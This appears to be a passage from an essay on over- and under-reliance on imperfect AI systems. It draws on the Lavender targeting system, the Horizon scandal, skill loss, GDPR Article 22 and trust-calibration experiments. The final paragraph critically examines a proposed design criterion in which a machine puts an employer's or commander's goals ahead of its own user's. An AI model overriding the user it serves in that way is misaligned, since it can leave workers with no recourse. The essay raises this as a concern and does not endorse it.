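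Jovchevski and colleagues do not treat pressure of this kind as automation bias, because it doesn't come from too much trust. They make a similar point about Lavender, an AI system that proposed military targets in Gaza. Israeli analysts reportedly sometimes spent only seconds on each target. To the extent that the analysts had no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system, not to automation bias. This moves much of the responsibility from the analyst to whoever set the pace of the work.

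Often, though, nobody has taken away a better option. The driver came without a map, and a village may have no doctor because none wants to live there. But in the Horizon case, the Post Office's contracts and procedures kept sub-postmasters from using any other accounts.

### The harm that sensible reliance can do

A sensible choice can still turn out badly. If 1,000 people without a doctor follow a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, about 400 will follow bad advice, even if each was right to think that using it was better than doing nothing. Such choices also harm some people who had no say in them. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who makes grave decisions about others must be able to justify each one by the facts of the case. If she has evidence that the system is wrong in that case, she can't justify following it just because it is usually right. A nurse who has only a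 mediocre diagnostic program and no contrary evidence can more easily justify relying on it, but she should at least tell the patient how often it errs.

Relying on a system can also destroy the skill people would need to do without it. People who stop doing a task gradually get worse at it, and newcomers may never learn to do it well. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that people who lose their skill may also lose confidence in their own judgement, which makes them even less likely to question the system.

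Suppose a technician is right 75% of the time and a new system is right 80% of the time. She sensibly relies on the system, and after some years without practice her own accuracy has fallen to 60%. An update then lowers the system's accuracy to 70%. She should keep relying on it because it is still more accurate than she is, even though she would have refused a 70% accurate system at the start. Each decision was reasonable when she made it, but she now depends on a system that is less accurate than she used to be.

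Regular practice could prevent this with only a small loss of accuracy. Suppose the system breaks down during 5 of every 100 tasks, and doing 10 of the others by hand is enough to preserve the technician's skill. The practice means she gets 0.5 fewer answers right per 100 tasks (10 × 0.05). But during the breakdowns, she is right 75% of the time instead of 60%, which adds 0.75 right answers (5 × 0.15). She therefore gains 0.25 right answers per 100 tasks overall, not counting the protection that practice gives her against a bad update.

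Developers may also mistake reluctant reliance for approval. Counting how often people return to a chatbot doesn't distinguish patients who return because they have no doctor from those who return because they are satisfied. The company may then see no reason to improve the chatbot, and a health service may feel less pressure to shorten its waits. To tell the two groups apart, developers could ask users what they would have done without the system, or check whether use falls when a clinic opens nearby.

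### What helps when the alternatives are missing

Lowering people's trust in a poor system does not meet the need that led them to use it. The driver already knows that the app is often wrong, so a warning to that effect would add nothing. If an exaggerated warning convinced her that the app was right only 20% of the time, she would start guessing, and her chance of choosing the right street would fall from 60% to 33%.

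The remedies that Jovchevski and colleagues propose have the same limitation. One, which they call a Reflection Machine, prompts users to think critically about a recommendation before accepting it. Another, a defeater, warns users that a particular output may be unreliable and requires them to check other indicators before deciding. These could help the loan officer, who has relevant knowledge and time to use it, but not the driver, who has nothing to check. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend these tools only for tasks without severe time pressure.

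If the app's maker raised its accuracy from 60% to 80%, she would take the right street more often without changing her behaviour or her opinion of the app. But she would still depend on it completely, so she would have no protection if it later got worse.

A human fallback gives people another option, and it doesn't have to handle every case. Suppose a medical chatbot is right 90% of the time on half of the questions it gets and 30% of the time on the other half, so it is right 60% of the time overall. If it could identify the harder half and pass those questions to a nurse who is right 90% of the time, patients would get right answers 90% of the time and the nurse would handle only half of the questions. This works only if the chatbot can recognise the hard questions and the nurse is available when patients need her. A fallback that is open only in office hours would not help a student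 who asks a chatbot at 2 AM.

The law can give people a right to a human alternative in some cases. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but it must then give the person at least "the right to obtain human intervention" from the organisation.

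Someone refused a loan by a bank's software could use this right. It does much less for people who choose to consult a poor system themselves, such as a chatbot, because its maker has made no decision about them. It would probably not have protected sub-postmasters either, since people at the Post Office decided to pursue them. Even where the right applies, a reviewer who fears the consequences of overruling the software, or who has only a minute for each case, may simply approve its decision.

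### What helps when people are slow to trust

Someone who refuses a good system already has an alternative, so more options won't help. She needs a reason to think the system is better than what she does now, and an easy way to find out whether it is.

A trial can show a user how well a program performs without asking her to take any risk. She works as usual while the program does the same tasks in the background, and then she sees both sets of results. This would break the feedback loop in which people who don't use a system never see it succeed. The trial should compare the program's accuracy with her own, because hearing that the program is right 85% of the time means little to someone who believes she is right 95% of the time.

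A good record is not always enough to persuade people to use a system. The students who rejected the better soldier-spotting program had already seen how well it performed. Giving people some control over the output may do more. In a 2018 paper on overcoming algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants in paid forecasting tasks choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. In one experiment, about a third chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast slightly.

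Participants were about as willing to use the algorithm whether they could adjust its forecasts a little or a lot, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily much. Those who could make changes also performed better, because more of them used the algorithm. When changes are tightly limited, even a bad adjustment can do little damage. But the experiments dealt with reluctance to use an algorithm that people knew was imperfect, and did not test whether control helps people with a low propensity to trust more than it helps others.

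Srinivasan and Thomason ran further experiments with laypeople, doctors and a simulated AI. They tried to correct users' trust as it changed during the task by adjusting the AI's behavior to each user's latest trust rating, a method they call trust-adaptive interventions.

When a participant's trust was 4 out of 10 or lower, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons its answer might be wrong. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The table shows the changes at those moments, compared with participants who received only the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

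| Participant's trust | What the AI added | Change in the error it targeted | Change in accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Reasons for its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons against its answer | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

*The ranges cover the different groups of participants.*

The timing of interventions mattered. Doctors who saw supporting explanations with every case made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who saw none. A ten-second pause before the final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

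The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, in a test with two groups of 30 people. When trust was low, the share of correct answers that participants rejected fell from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, the share of wrong answers that they accepted fell from 56% to 42%. These are large improvements, but participants still misjudged more than 40% of these answers.

The experiments leave some doubt about what caused the improvement. Participants who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so the extra time may account for part of the explanation's apparent effect. The main comparisons include only problems that participants started when their trust was low or high. An intervention can change who reaches those levels and when, so the people compared may have differed in other ways.

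Srinivasan and Thomason's interventions address reliance that goes wrong because trust is too low or too high. They don't address a lack of alternatives, because every participant could keep their first answer, and they don't directly address a low general propensity to trust. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which propensity did not predict reliance, and they studied trust that changed from one problem to the next. A wary person who never opens the program would not see its explanations. A persuasive explanation from a bad app might make the driver feel better about a turn she was going to take anyway.

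### Whether calibrated trust is enough

Most of these remedies are meant to match people's trust or reliance to what a system can do. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that this will not be enough for people who work closely with AI. Research on calibration mostly assumes that a person supervises a machine and needs the right information about it at the right time. In complex work, people may still have to make hard decisions even with all the information, and more of it may only overwhelm them.

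Chiou and Lee want designers to consider "responsivity", a machine's ability to anticipate what people need and respond usefully as situations and goals change. A responsive navigation app might accept a driver's report that a road is closed, warn her that its map of the district is old, and offer to connect her with someone at her destination. That person would give her an alternative to the app, which calibrating her trust in it could not.

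This is a fair criticism of calibration as the only aim, because the driver's trust may already be perfectly calibrated while she is still lost. But responsivity cannot replace calibration. An app that apologises, adapts and offers help may seem better than it is, and the driver still needs to know how often its directions are right before she can compare it with asking a stranger. Chiou and Lee accept that people need the right information, and they say that researchers must make the responsivity approach testable. They were still developing a way to score responsivity and had not yet tested it on users.

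One of their proposed criteria would also need safeguards. It requires a machine to put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of its user's goals when the two conflict. That may suit a military team whose members have agreed on a mission. In a workplace, an employer could set the shared goals alone, and a system that put those goals first could leave a worker who disputes its output with no more choice than the sub-postmasters had.
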